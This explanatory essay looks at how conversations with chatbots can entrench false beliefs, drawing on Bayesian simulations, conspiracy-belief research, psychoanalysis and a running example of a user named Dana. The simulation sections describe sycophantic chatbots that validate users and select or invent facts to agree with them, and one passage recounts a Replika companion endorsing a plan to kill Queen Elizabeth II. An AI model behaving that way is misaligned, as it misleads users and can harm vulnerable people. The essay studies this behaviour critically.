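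Participants in the random group dropped out more often before the final rating (16% against 2% in the confirming group). This may have distorted the confidence figures somewhat, but it could hardly explain a gap of 66 points. A number puzzle also matters much less to people than a belief about their job, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for such beliefs.

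They also prove why confirming examples can't help. Suppose a user has seen some data $d_0$ and tells the chatbot one hypothesis, picked in proportion to how probable each seems. The chatbot then produces an example $d_1$ of the kind that hypothesis predicts, and the user takes it for a fair sample of the world. For any hypothesis $h$, averaged over what the user might say and what the chatbot might produce,

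$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

On average, the examples match what the user already expected to see, so on average they don't change the user's belief in the true hypothesis.

Individual users do become certain, however. Imagine 100 people who each give the true rule a probability of 30%. About 30 of them will state it, receive examples that fit it and end up sure of it. The other 70 will end up just as sure of a false one. The average confidence in the true rule will still be 30%.

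### A simulated conversation, step by step

Kartik Chandra and colleagues studied a longer exchange in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and the user initially gives that answer a 50% probability. Each round has four steps.

1. **The user states an opinion.** She picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she writes that they are dangerous 70% of the time.
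2. **The bot gathers two facts**, such as two headlines from that day's news. Each points toward the true answer with a probability of 3/5 and toward the false one with a probability of 2/5.
3. **The bot reports one fact.** In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if necessary.
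4. **The user updates her belief** by Bayes's theorem, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer.

The arithmetic is simple for a naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. A fact pointing toward danger is then 3/5 likely if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 likely if they are safe, so its likelihood ratio is

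$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

Her odds start at 1 to 1. Each reply that favors danger multiplies them by 1.5, and each reply that favors safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After 11 net confirmations her odds are $1.5^{11}$, or about 86 to 1, which is 98.9% confidence. The twelfth brings them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. No single reply was strong evidence, and she calculated correctly.

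Her assumption was wrong. If every reply is sycophantic and the bot can invent facts, what it reports depends only on what she has just said, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 50%. In the simulation, half of such users end up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood, largely depending on which opinion they happened to express first. The bot favors neither opinion and only validates each message.

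To check that sycophancy mattered, not just false information, the researchers also simulated a bot that invented facts at random. This bot caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every level, because the facts it invented did not depend on the user's opinions.

### Why selected truths are enough

Limiting the bot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, and the settings show why.

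When the user writes that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant can confirm this false opinion with a true headline if either of its two headlines points that way. Both point toward safety in 36% of rounds (3/5 × 3/5), so the bot can confirm the opinion in the other 64%. An impartial bot would do so in 40%. A user who kept repeating the opinion to the truthful sycophant would gain 28 net confirmations per 100 rounds (64 minus 36), and would need about 43 rounds to collect twelve.

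The simulated user doesn't always repeat the falsehood, since she states each opinion in proportion to her belief in it. With a bot whose every reply is sycophantic but true, the headlines favor the truth on balance until she is about 71% confident of the falsehood, and then they favor the falsehood. If bad luck gives her three net confirmations of the falsehood early on, her confidence in it rises from 50% to 77%, and from there it is more likely to keep rising than to come back down. If the conversations had no time limit, about 15% of naive users would eventually pass 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1% of those talking to an impartial bot.

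Real chatbots can choose from more than two headlines. With five, a truthful sycophant could confirm the false opinion 92% of the time. A web search may return hundreds.

### Why warnings help without curing

An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and how sycophantic replies work, but not how often the bot gives them. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the answer to her question together.

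| | Bot that can invent facts | Bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals become more common as sycophancy increases, up to 50% of conversations | Fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial bot even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals. The excess is significant when 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic, and the rate falls from 60% on | Fewer than for a naive user, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from 20% on |

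For the informed user, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect among true facts, and the rates of agreement support this. A bot that invents facts to agree with everything is easy to detect. A truthful sycophant agrees with a mistaken user 64% of the time, close to the 60% rate at which an impartial bot agrees with a correct user. These two users therefore have almost the same experience, as long as neither changes their opinion.

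They could tell the two bots apart by arguing the other side, because the impartial bot would then agree 40% of the time and the sycophantic one 84%. Dana could try this in a new chat, with memory switched off, by posing as someone who thinks a friend is worrying over nothing and describing the same week.

A real user may also notice sycophancy and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some people became more skeptical once they noticed it, while others accepted it, including one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Chandra and colleagues also cite two people whose transcripts show that they kept spiraling after they began to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

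The informed user's problem resembles Bayesian persuasion, an idea in economics that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. A prosecutor can win more convictions from a perfectly rational judge, even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor then chooses a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60 people. The judge has made no error, and the average estimate of guilt across all defendants is still 30%. But the prosecutor chose a test that brings as many defendants as possible just up to the threshold.

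Unlike the prosecutor, who wants convictions, the bot has no preferred answer, and the informed user has to estimate how sycophantic it is, while the judge knows the test exactly. But neither the judge nor the user can recover the omitted evidence just by knowing how the rest was selected.

Probability theory also limits how often an informed user can go wrong. If her initial assumptions about sycophancy match the bots she actually meets, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the false answer is at most 1 in 99 averaged over those bots, though it can be higher with a particular bot. This limit doesn't apply to a naive user, so the paper's title mainly describes people who reason perfectly from a false idea of what a chatbot does. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small added risk affects many people when a billion use the product.

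### How realistic the model is

The simulation does not show that spirals are inevitable or estimate how common they are. Its user only chooses between the same two answers, so it does not model the escalation that United Nations University describes in an online summary of the paper, in which a user returns each time with a "bolder, more extreme version of the idea". Such escalation may well happen in real conversations.

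In the model, every round also adds two new facts, but Dana had none on most evenings. A careful Bayesian who noticed this would have stopped updating. To explain her growing confidence, we also need the psychology, especially the tendency to reinterpret old evidence and then count it again.

Chandra and colleagues, citing work by Fanous and colleagues, estimate that roughly 50 to 70% of real chatbots' replies are sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths report from the same work that models behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 15%. The 15% figure is closer to the behavior that causes the harm in the simulation, and both figures come from models that are now old.

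Real people probably fall somewhere between the naive and the informed user. Participants in the political experiments considered agreeable chatbots unbiased, as the naive user does. Brenner's students knew they had read only one side but still didn't allow for it enough.

Logs of real delusional conversations give some support to the model's central assumption that influence runs both ways. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compared a statistical model in which the chatbot's messages influence the person's with one that leaves this influence out. The two-way model fitted the logs much better ($\chi^2 = 2988$, with 3 degrees of freedom), though a good fit is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages, and the people in 15% of theirs.

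The most important assumption is that the simulated user learns about the question only from the bot, which is the isolation that critics of coherentism describe. Relaxing this assumption changes the result considerably. The user who keeps repeating the false opinion to a truthful sycophant gains 0.28 net confirmations per round. If she also read one headline per round that nobody had selected for her, her gain would fall to 0.08, because such a headline would favor the truth slightly more often than not. With two such headlines, she would on average move toward the truth. If the bot invented a confirming fact every time, she would need more than five headlines per round to move toward the truth.

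Later work has begun to consider the influence of other people. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses mathematics from physics to model a belief as something like a ball that is pushed around by random jolts and can settle in either of two valleys, one true and one false. The model includes a way to dislodge a user from the false valley. The paper proposes studying next whether knowledgeable teachers or other users would lower the barrier between the valleys, and *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends this kind of model to networks.

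## What research on conspiracy beliefs shows about closed belief systems

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a secret plot by powerful people, usually with a sinister aim. Some of these theories are true. For three decades, psychologists have studied whether people who believe them have closed belief systems, in which beliefs support one another and outside evidence has little effect. Early studies concluded that they do, but later studies have considerably weakened that conclusion.

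### One conspiracy belief as evidence for another

*Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 348 people in southwestern New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories. Of those surveyed, 94% thought at least one theory was at least probably true. People who believed one theory were more likely to believe others, including some on unrelated subjects. The belief that a government laboratory had created the AIDS virus correlated at 0.32 with the belief that Ronald Reagan and George Bush had conspired with Iran to delay the release of American hostages. But the correlation was only 0.03 between the belief that evidence of flying saucers had been hidden and the belief in a Japanese plot against the American economy.

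Goertzel's explanation was that some people have a monological belief system, in which "each of the beliefs serves as evidence for each of the other beliefs". They apply the same explanation to everything, whereas people with a dialogical system look at the facts of each new case.

He took the distinction from his son Ben, who set it out in *Biological Metaphors of Belief* (1994). A dialogical explanation has something to do with the event it explains, and it changes when the event changes. Ben Goertzel expressed the second condition as a ratio:

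$$\frac{d(S(y*z),\ S(y*z'))}{d_{\#}(z,\ z')}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two events, $y$ is a person's process for explaining things, and $S(y*z)$ is the structure of the explanation it produces for $z$. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two explanations, and the bottom is the difference between the events. If the ratio stays near zero, the person explains very different events in the same way. Dana's manager sent her a curt email and later thanked her warmly, and Dana and the chatbot explained both as part of a plan to get rid of her. Ben Goertzel gave no practical way to measure these differences, so the ratio clarifies the idea but doesn't provide a test.

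Hagen (2018) argues in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems* that the theory conflates two claims. The first is that conspiracy believers treat some of their beliefs as evidence for others. The surveys support this, but everyone does it, often rightly. Someone who knew that al-Qaeda had bombed embassies in Africa had good reason to suspect it of the September 11 attacks. The second claim is that conspiracy believers ignore evidence about the case at hand, and Goertzel had no data for this. The psychologists Robbie Sutton and Karen Douglas reached a similar conclusion in 2014, pointing out that websites about September 11 go into great detail about the melting point of steel and the temperature of burning aviation fuel.

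Hagen thinks much of the evidence for conspiracy theories about September 11 and the Kennedy assassination is good, so he is not a neutral observer. His distinction is still sound. But a large collection of facts doesn't show that someone is open to correction, because people can collect only the facts that suit them.

Ted Goertzel knew that a single survey could not show one belief leading to another, and he called for data collected over time. A credible test took three decades to appear. Williams, Marques and colleagues (2022) first surveyed 1,553 American adults and found that a network of mutually supporting beliefs fitted the answers better than a single underlying tendency to believe in conspiracies. For *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory Lead a Person to…* (Williams, Marques and colleagues, 2025), they questioned 498 people every month for seven months and another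 978 every month for thirteen. When someone's belief in one theory rose, their belief in others tended to be higher a month later, "but only very slightly", as Williams told PsyPost in *New research supports the rabbit hole model of conspiratorial thinking*.

Even this small effect is uncertain. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reanalyzed the same data with other statistical models. Depending on the model, belief in one conspiracy theory appeared to increase belief in others, decrease it, or have no effect. The monological theory could still be right about a minority of people whose results don't show up in an average, but nobody has yet shown that conspiracy beliefs generally strengthen one another.

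### Whether people believe contradictions

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) found that students who agreed more with one conspiracy theory also tended to agree more with another that contradicted it. This pattern would be unexpected if conspiracy beliefs supported one another directly. Among 137 British students, those who agreed more that Princess Diana had faked her own death also tended to agree more that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, 102 students rated theories about Osama bin Laden a few weeks after American forces killed him in a raid. Those who found it more credible that he was already dead before the raid also tended to find it more credible that he was still alive (0.21).

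The researchers explained this by a higher-level belief that the authorities were hiding something, which fits both theories about bin Laden. Once they controlled for this belief, endorsing one theory no longer helped to predict endorsing the other. In terms of Thagard's explanatory coherence, each theory gains so much support from distrust of the authorities that the conflict between them matters little. The researchers concluded that believing bin Laden is alive is "apparently no obstacle to believing that he has been dead for years".

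The data don't support that sentence, though it made the study famous. In the second study, the students rated how plausible, convincing and coherent each theory was, and how far they agreed with it. Hagen cites the philosopher Lee Basham's example of lost keys. You may strongly suspect that they are in the front door and also strongly suspect that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places. Few of the students can have believed that Diana faked her death anyway, since their average agreement was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7.

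Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found the further problem that two beliefs can correlate because many people reject both. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who rate two contradictory theories from 1 to 5, eighty accept the official story and give both theories a 1. Ten give the first theory a 5 and the second a 2, and ten do the reverse. Nobody believes both theories, yet the correlation across the group is 0.38.

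To see whether this explained the earlier results, the researchers ran four studies asking 7,641 people about 28 pairs of contradictory theories and whether they accepted the official account. Across all participants, the average correlation between belief in one theory and belief in its contradictory pair was 0.40, so the original finding held up. Among those who accepted the official account, it was 0.43. Among those who rejected it, and who might therefore have believed two conspiracy theories at once, it was −0.13. For pairs that required someone to be both dead and alive, it was −0.25.

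People who reject an official story therefore usually choose among the alternatives. In the fourth study, 503 of 788 Americans rejected the official account that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had killed himself in jail. On the five-point scale, they rated the theory that someone murdered him at 4.14 on average, and the theory that he bought his way out at only 1.73. The exceptions included Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change. Among them, belief that it is natural and belief that it isn't happening correlated at 0.33. Some individuals believe contradictory theories, but van Prooijen calls them "the exceptions, not the rule" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally, but They Don't Generally Believe Contradictory Claims*. He adds that people who reject every theory may also have inflated the correlations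 between compatible ones, which first led researchers to think that conspiracy beliefs form a system.

The new results fit Wood and colleagues' explanation better than their conclusion. Wood and colleagues themselves found no link between belief in the two theories among people who were equally suspicious of a cover-up, and van Prooijen and colleagues found much the same among people who rejected the official story. Distrust can make several alternatives seem more plausible without making anyone accept them all.

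### Coherent distrust and incoherent details

Contradictions are easier to find in public argument. *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science* (Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd, 2016) collects incompatible claims by opponents of climate science. One is that thermometer records are too unreliable to show any warming, and another is that warming stopped in 1998, which nobody could know without reliable records. The Australian writer Ian Plimer stated in a single book both that carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm and that temperature and carbon dioxide are not connected.

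Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that such claims share the very general idea that something must be wrong with the science. Each claim fits this idea, so a person who cares mainly about the idea may not notice that the claims conflict. But most of their examples combine statements by different people, and a movement can contradict itself even if each member is consistent. They also relied on the Diana study, which now looks much weaker as evidence about individuals. Plimer's book is better evidence, but it is only one book.

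A system that contains a contradiction isn't coherent by BonJour's first criterion, but it can still feel coherent to someone who checks each new claim only against the central one. Suppose Dana's manager leaves a message unanswered on Monday, and the chatbot suggests that she no longer cares what Dana does. On Wednesday the manager asks about Dana's hours, and the chatbot suggests that she is watching Dana closely. Each suggestion fits the theory that the manager is hostile, but they fit badly with each other. Dana might miss this if she discusses each event with the chatbot on the evening it happens.

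### How a belief becomes self-sealing

A belief is self-sealing when the person who holds it reads evidence against it as evidence for it. Lewandowsky and colleagues give an example from 2009, when someone stole climate scientists' emails and published them. Critics claimed the emails revealed misconduct. Nine investigations found the allegations groundless, but an American congressman called the exonerations a "whitewash". On blogs hostile to climate science, discussion of the affair more than doubled between 2010 and 2013.

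An example with invented numbers shows how nine exonerations can strengthen an accusation. Suppose a man is 50% confident that the scientists committed fraud. He assumes that the investigations are independent and that an honest one clears innocent scientists 90% of the time and guilty ones 30% of the time. He also allows a 1% chance that there was fraud and every investigator is covering it up, in which case all nine are certain to clear the scientists.

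| Possibility | Before the investigations | After nine exonerations |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 50% | 95% |
| Fraud, with honest investigators | 49% | less than 0.01% |
| Fraud, with a cover-up by all the investigators | 1% | 5% |

The cover-up does become more likely, because it predicted the exonerations better than innocence did, but the overall probability of fraud falls from 50% to 5%. The man gets a different result if he thinks of the cover-up only when the exonerations arrive and then treats it as his theory all along. He mistakenly gives the cover-up the whole 50% that belonged to fraud in general, even though it adds a large claim that was improbable to begin with, and ends up 72% confident.

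Next he looks for a document that orders the fraud and finds none. He concludes that the plotters destroyed it. If he had found one, he would have treated it as proof. Probability theory does not allow both outcomes to support him. For any claim $H$ and any possible piece of evidence $E$,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$$

His current confidence has to equal the average of his confidence after finding the document and his confidence after not finding it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if finding the document would make him more confident, not finding it has to make him less confident. The drop may be tiny, since careful plotters leave few documents.

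Then the scientists deny everything. Guilty and innocent people both tend to deny accusations, so the man is right to give the denial little weight. But he is wrong if he thinks that only guilty people would bother to deny it, when he would also have taken their silence as an admission.

In 2011 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman described two ways people protect a belief from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside the belief system to defend it, while an epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system itself. Conspiracy theories contain such a mechanism, because a secret plot is supposed to leave little evidence and its members are supposed to lie. A believer can use it just by applying the theory, without being stubborn or dishonest.

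Dana's theory has the same feature. A manager who secretly plans to dismiss someone may well act friendly, so Dana and the chatbot could easily count the warm thanks as evidence for the theory. If her manager became cold, they could count that as evidence for it too.

### When suspicion is reasonable

Real conspirators lie and destroy documents. The philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out in 1999 that this makes some resistance to contrary evidence reasonable, since someone investigating a real plot should expect to find planted evidence. Keeley also attributed much of the appeal of conspiracy theories to what he called errant data, facts that the official account doesn't explain or that contradict it. A conspiracy theory can often explain both these facts and the ones the official account explains, which makes it look like the better theory.

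Explaining everything is a doubtful advantage, though, because some of the data about any large event will be wrong. Witnesses misremember and clerks mistype dates, so even a true account should leave a few things unexplained. Keeley's main objection was that as years pass without proof, believers have to include more and more people in the plot, such as journalists, judges and scientists, to explain why nobody has exposed it. In the end they distrust so many sources that they have little reason to believe anything about public life.

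Even so, many philosophers reject any general presumption against conspiracy theories. Matthew Dentith, a leading defender of this position, holds that we should judge each theory on its own evidence, as we would any other explanation. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes a definition by Douglas and Sutton, who accept that a given conspiracy theory may be true or plausible but hold that such theories as a group are more often false than other kinds of belief. Both views can be right, because a poor record for the whole group would justify a low starting probability, which evidence about the particular case could still raise.

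How low the starting probability should be depends on how often real conspiracies occur, and some people have good reason to set it higher than others. American political activists long suspected that the government was infiltrating their movements, and *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* recounts that they were right. The FBI program, COINTELPRO, came to light after citizens stole files from an FBI office and gave them to the press. In the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. Goertzel found that 31% of Black respondents thought the government had deliberately spread AIDS in Black communities, and he noted that people who know about Tuskegee find such an idea less absurd.

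People who suspected that medical abuse was behind AIDS because of the Tuskegee study were wrong, but they had more reason for suspicion than someone who had never heard of the study. Knowing about Tuskegee makes another medical abuse more plausible even before considering specific evidence, but it provides no information about where a particular virus came from.

Too much trust also leads to mistakes. Hagen describes an experiment by Viren Swami and colleagues in which people who believed existing conspiracy theories were more accepting of one the researchers made up about the energy drink Red Bull. Participants couldn't answer "don't know," so they could only go by how common they thought such plots were. Michael Wood later found the opposite weakness. People who rejected speculative conspiracy theories were also more likely to reject documented conspiracies, such as the CIA's mind-control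 experiments.

Dana was once laid off, so she is entitled to worry about her job a little more than a colleague who never was. That experience can justify her asking questions about the invitations, but she can't use it to answer them.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and motivated reasoning

Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two of the ways people can lose touch with outside evidence, which call for different kinds of help. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other views because their sources happen to leave them out, while people in an echo chamber hear those views but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, especially if the group has warned its members what outsiders will say.

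Motivated reasoning is also different, because it starts from what a person wants to believe. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that people who strongly favor free markets resist climate science because accepting it would mean accepting regulation or taxes. They cite a statistical model of survey answers in which the strongest supporters of free markets reacted to news of scientific agreement by trusting scientists less and accepting fewer basic facts about the climate.

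| | Why outside evidence doesn't correct the belief | What it could look like for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic bubble | It doesn't reach the person | She talks only to friends who have never met her manager |
| Echo chamber | The person distrusts the people who provide it | Her friends have convinced her that colleagues always side with management |
| Motivated reasoning | The person wants a different answer | She wants to resign and is looking for a justification |
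| Coherentist trap | Nobody looks for it, or the person and the chatbot reinterpret it, while their beliefs come to support one another more | She becomes surer each evening without asking about the invitations |

These states can overlap. On the first evening Dana was in something close to a bubble, since the chatbot had only her account, and one message from a colleague could have ended it. If she later concluded, with the chatbot's support, that her colleagues were protecting the manager, the same message would no longer help, and she would be in a small echo chamber. Dana needs no motive for any of this, and would much prefer to be wrong about her manager.

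### What carries over to a conversation with a chatbot

None of this research studied conversations with chatbots. Most of the studies asked people to rate statements about famous public events, so their correlations don't measure how often a private conversation goes wrong. But the studies do show that inferring a closed mind from a pattern of answers is risky. Someone who brings several suspicions to a chatbot may be weighing them as competing explanations.

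Self-sealing carries over more directly, because it depends on how a person treats evidence and not on the subject. A chatbot can make it easier. A believer who meets an awkward fact usually has to think of an explanation or find someone else's, but Dana can type in the fact and get an explanation fitted to her own case within seconds. The explanations may differ so much in detail that they look like careful responses to each event. They might even count as dialogical by Ben Goertzel's ratio, though the conclusion about her manager never changes. To notice the problem, Dana would have to ask what event would have led to a different conclusion.

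Keeley's objection is weaker when applied to Dana's theory. Faking a moon landing would require thousands of people to keep quiet, which counts against the claim that it happened, whereas a single manager could plot to push Dana out. She can explain away a great deal of contrary evidence before she has to suppose that anyone else is involved, so her theory may never become as implausible as a large political conspiracy.

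The greatest difference is that Dana has no community built around her belief. Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond “monologicality”?*, interviewed conspiracy believers and found that many felt part of a community and described a personal journey of conversion, which doesn't fit the picture of people who speak only to themselves. Such a community can make a belief hard to give up, because the believer may lose friends along with it. Dana would lose no friends by changing her mind about her manager, so in that respect she should find it easier.

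But communities also bring believers into contact with people who hold rival theories. Some who doubted the official account of the bin Laden raid thought he had died years earlier, and others thought he was still alive, so a believer could meet objections even from fellow doubters. Hagen notes that many conspiracy theorists seek out debates with people who accept the official story. These debates may not change many minds, but believers do hear the other side. Dana's conversation with the chatbot has no audience, and no one in it defends a competing theory unless she asks the chatbot to.

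The chatbot can also keep discussing the manager for as long as Dana likes, long after a friend would have tired of the subject. It could just as easily keep raising objections, and chatbots have talked some people out of conspiracy beliefs, but those objections have to draw on something other than Dana's own account.

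## Interpreting one's own life with a chatbot

Dana could test her theory about her manager by asking a colleague or reading two meeting agendas. Her other conclusion, that she has always been "the one who gets discarded", is much harder to test because few private events leave a public record. The chatbot has only her account of the friend who drifted away and the employer who cut her job.

An account of oneself can also change the person it describes. If Dana expects people to drop her, she may stop calling them, and some will then drift away. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people use computers, found 30 studies that treat the self as a story people keep revising. It cites a model of this process called "selves creating stories creating selves".

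### Three kinds of belief in one sentence

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler distinguishes self-knowledge (factual information about oneself), self-understanding (the interpretation of that information) and self-narratives (the stories people tell about who they are and are becoming). She adds that the three depend on one another. Separating the parts of a self-interpretation by what could show each one wrong can help in deciding what evidence it needs.

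| Kind of belief | Dana's version | What could show it to be wrong | Does the isolation objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events and their causes | Her friend dropped her, and her employer singled her out | Old messages, the friend's own account, the number of jobs the employer cut | Yes |
| Predictions about oneself | The next friend will drop her too | What the next friend does | Yes, but her belief may influence the outcome |
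| Meanings and values | These losses are the most important thing about her life | No single fact | Only to the facts the meaning relies on |

The word "always" belongs in the first row because it is a claim about how often something happened. Suppose Dana has had fifteen close friendships and jobs, and that the other side ends one in five such ties for most people but two in five for someone unusually prone to being discarded. With fifteen ties, an ordinary person then has an 83% chance of at least two endings like Dana's, and someone prone to being discarded has a 99.5% chance. Being able to name two therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

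Counting how many of her fifteen relationships ended this way would be much more informative. Exactly two such endings would be about ten times more probable if she is ordinary than if she isn't, while six would be nearly five times more probable if she isn't. Dana and the chatbot never made this count because they discussed only the relationships that ended.

Predictions have a further complication. Let $c$ be Dana's confidence that her next friend will drop her, and suppose that her own wariness raises the chance of it:

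$$q(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c$$

If Dana is 90% confident that the friend will leave, the real chance is 65%. Her belief has made the departure more likely, but it is still too pessimistic. Only a confidence of 40% would match the chance it produces. If the friend does leave, Dana will probably count this as fresh confirmation, although it isn't independent evidence, because her conversations with the chatbot helped bring it about. The departure also gives her no information about why her university friend drifted away.

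### Freud's jigsaw and the problem of suggestion

Psychoanalysts faced these problems long before chatbots. They too worked in private, mostly with what a patient told them, and had to decide when an interpretation was correct. In 1923 Sigmund Freud compared interpreting a dream to solving a jigsaw. He wrote that once the pieces form a meaningful picture, leave no gaps and fit the frame, one knows that the puzzle is solved and has no other solution.

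This is an argument from coherence, so the alternative systems objection applies to it. Fit is good evidence with a real jigsaw because somebody cut the pieces from a single picture and put all of them in the box. But Dana chose which pieces to bring to the chatbot and reshaped some of them with its help. Freud's own record is also a warning, because in 1896 he used a similar comparison to defend his theory that hysteria came from sexual abuse in early childhood, and he gave up that theory the following year.

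The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made the best-known case against such reasoning in a 1984 book, summarized in his *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (2010). He argued that what analysts observe in their sessions is not reliable data, and that it could not support Freud's theory of repression even if it were. The data are unreliable because an analyst can unintentionally convey what the patient is supposed to find, so the patient's agreement may be a product of suggestion.

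Freud knew of this danger. He replied in 1917 that an interpretation would resolve a patient's conflicts only if it tallied with something real in the patient, and that lasting recovery was therefore evidence that it was true. Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument and rejected it. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes the classic charge that one can explain whatever success the treatment has without supposing that patients gained true insight. They might recover because someone listened to them attentively for a year. Some defenders of psychoanalysis argue that Freud's texts don't support the charge of suggestion.

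If Dana felt relief and recognition when the chatbot described a pattern in her life, she would probably have felt much the same about several other patterns. Freud came to think that a patient's "yes" was weak evidence for an interpretation unless new memories followed it. But if Dana then remembered a classmate who left her out of a birthday party, the memory would add almost no support, since nearly anyone could produce one like it after an evening spent on the subject.

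Grünbaum's second answer applies even if nobody influenced Dana. If thinking about her manager always reminds her of her old friend, that shows the two are linked in her mind, but not that the same thing caused both events.

One advantage of a chatbot over an analyst here is that it leaves a transcript. Dana could scroll back and see that the chatbot mentioned a pattern first and that she then put it into a memorable phrase. This would show her that she did not arrive at the pattern independently, though not whether it is real.

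### Narrative truth and historical truth

In 1982 the American psychoanalyst Donald Spence distinguished two kinds of truth that Freud had conflated in his jigsaw analogy. An account has historical truth if it matches what happened, and narrative truth if it convinces people because it fits together well and leaves little unexplained. Spence thought that analysts often mistook narrative truth for historical truth. He also thought that a narrative could help a patient without being historically accurate, and that putting a vague memory into words could replace the memory with the words.

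Dana's account of herself has a good deal of narrative truth, because it gives the friend, the employer and the manager the same role. Its historical truth depends on details that she may no longer remember well. Perhaps the friend moved abroad with a new baby, and she and Dana both stopped writing. The accurate description would then be "we lost touch", even though "she discarded me" fits the story better.

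Some followers of Freud accepted that interpretations were about meaning and denied that psychoanalysis had ever been a science of causes. Grünbaum argued against this reading as well. It avoids his objections about evidence, but someone who gives up claims about causes can no longer tell Dana *why* her friendships end.

### Osler's argument that people hallucinate with AI

People usually speak of AI "hallucination" when a model produces a falsehood, such as a court case that never existed. Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that this overlooks cases where the error develops between a person and a chatbot. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

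1. People often think with the help of things outside their heads. In a famous example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook, which does for him what memory does for others. Osler holds that such thinking is distributed across the person and the tool, to a degree that depends on how much the person uses, trusts and personalizes it.
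2. People also think with one another. A long-married couple can piece together a holiday that neither remembers fully. Each corrects the other, and their agreement assures both that this is how things were.
3. A chatbot does both jobs. It stores and organizes a person's thoughts as a notebook does, and it responds like another person, even to users who know that it isn't one.
4. A false belief can therefore form and grow across the person and the chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot introduces the error. In other cases the error is the person's own, and the chatbot affirms and extends it.

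Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail. In December 2021 he spent weeks chatting with "Sarai", his companion on the app Replika. When he wrote that he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, Sarai replied that she was "impressed". When he described his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, the chatbot replied that the plan was wise and that he was well trained. On Christmas Day a police officer found him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

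Chail's false beliefs were his own, so a chatbot could have affirmed them without inventing any facts. He used the chatbot, Sarai, to think through his plan, as he might have used a diary, but he also asked whether it still loved him. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler suggests that Sarai's approval may have made Chail's delusions feel like part of a shared world, and so helped lead him to act on them.

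She rightly calls that suggestion speculative. Chail also heard voices and was depressed, and nobody can know what he would have done with only a diary. The case shows that a chatbot can affirm a delusion in great detail, but not that the chatbot caused the attack.

Her first premise is also controversial. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can influence a person's thinking without being part of it. Osler replies that much of her argument holds without the premise, which seems right. If Dana takes the chatbot's replies as confirmation from a second person, they can mislead her whether or not the chatbot is part of her thinking. Osler also accepts that "delusion" suits most of her examples better than "hallucination".

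Another objection is that other people can feed delusions too, as cults do. In Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler answers that cult members each have their own perspective on the world, and that joining a cult takes some effort or bad luck, while a chatbot is always available and always centers on the user. Married couples can also confirm each other's false memories, so the difference between chatbots and people here is one of degree.

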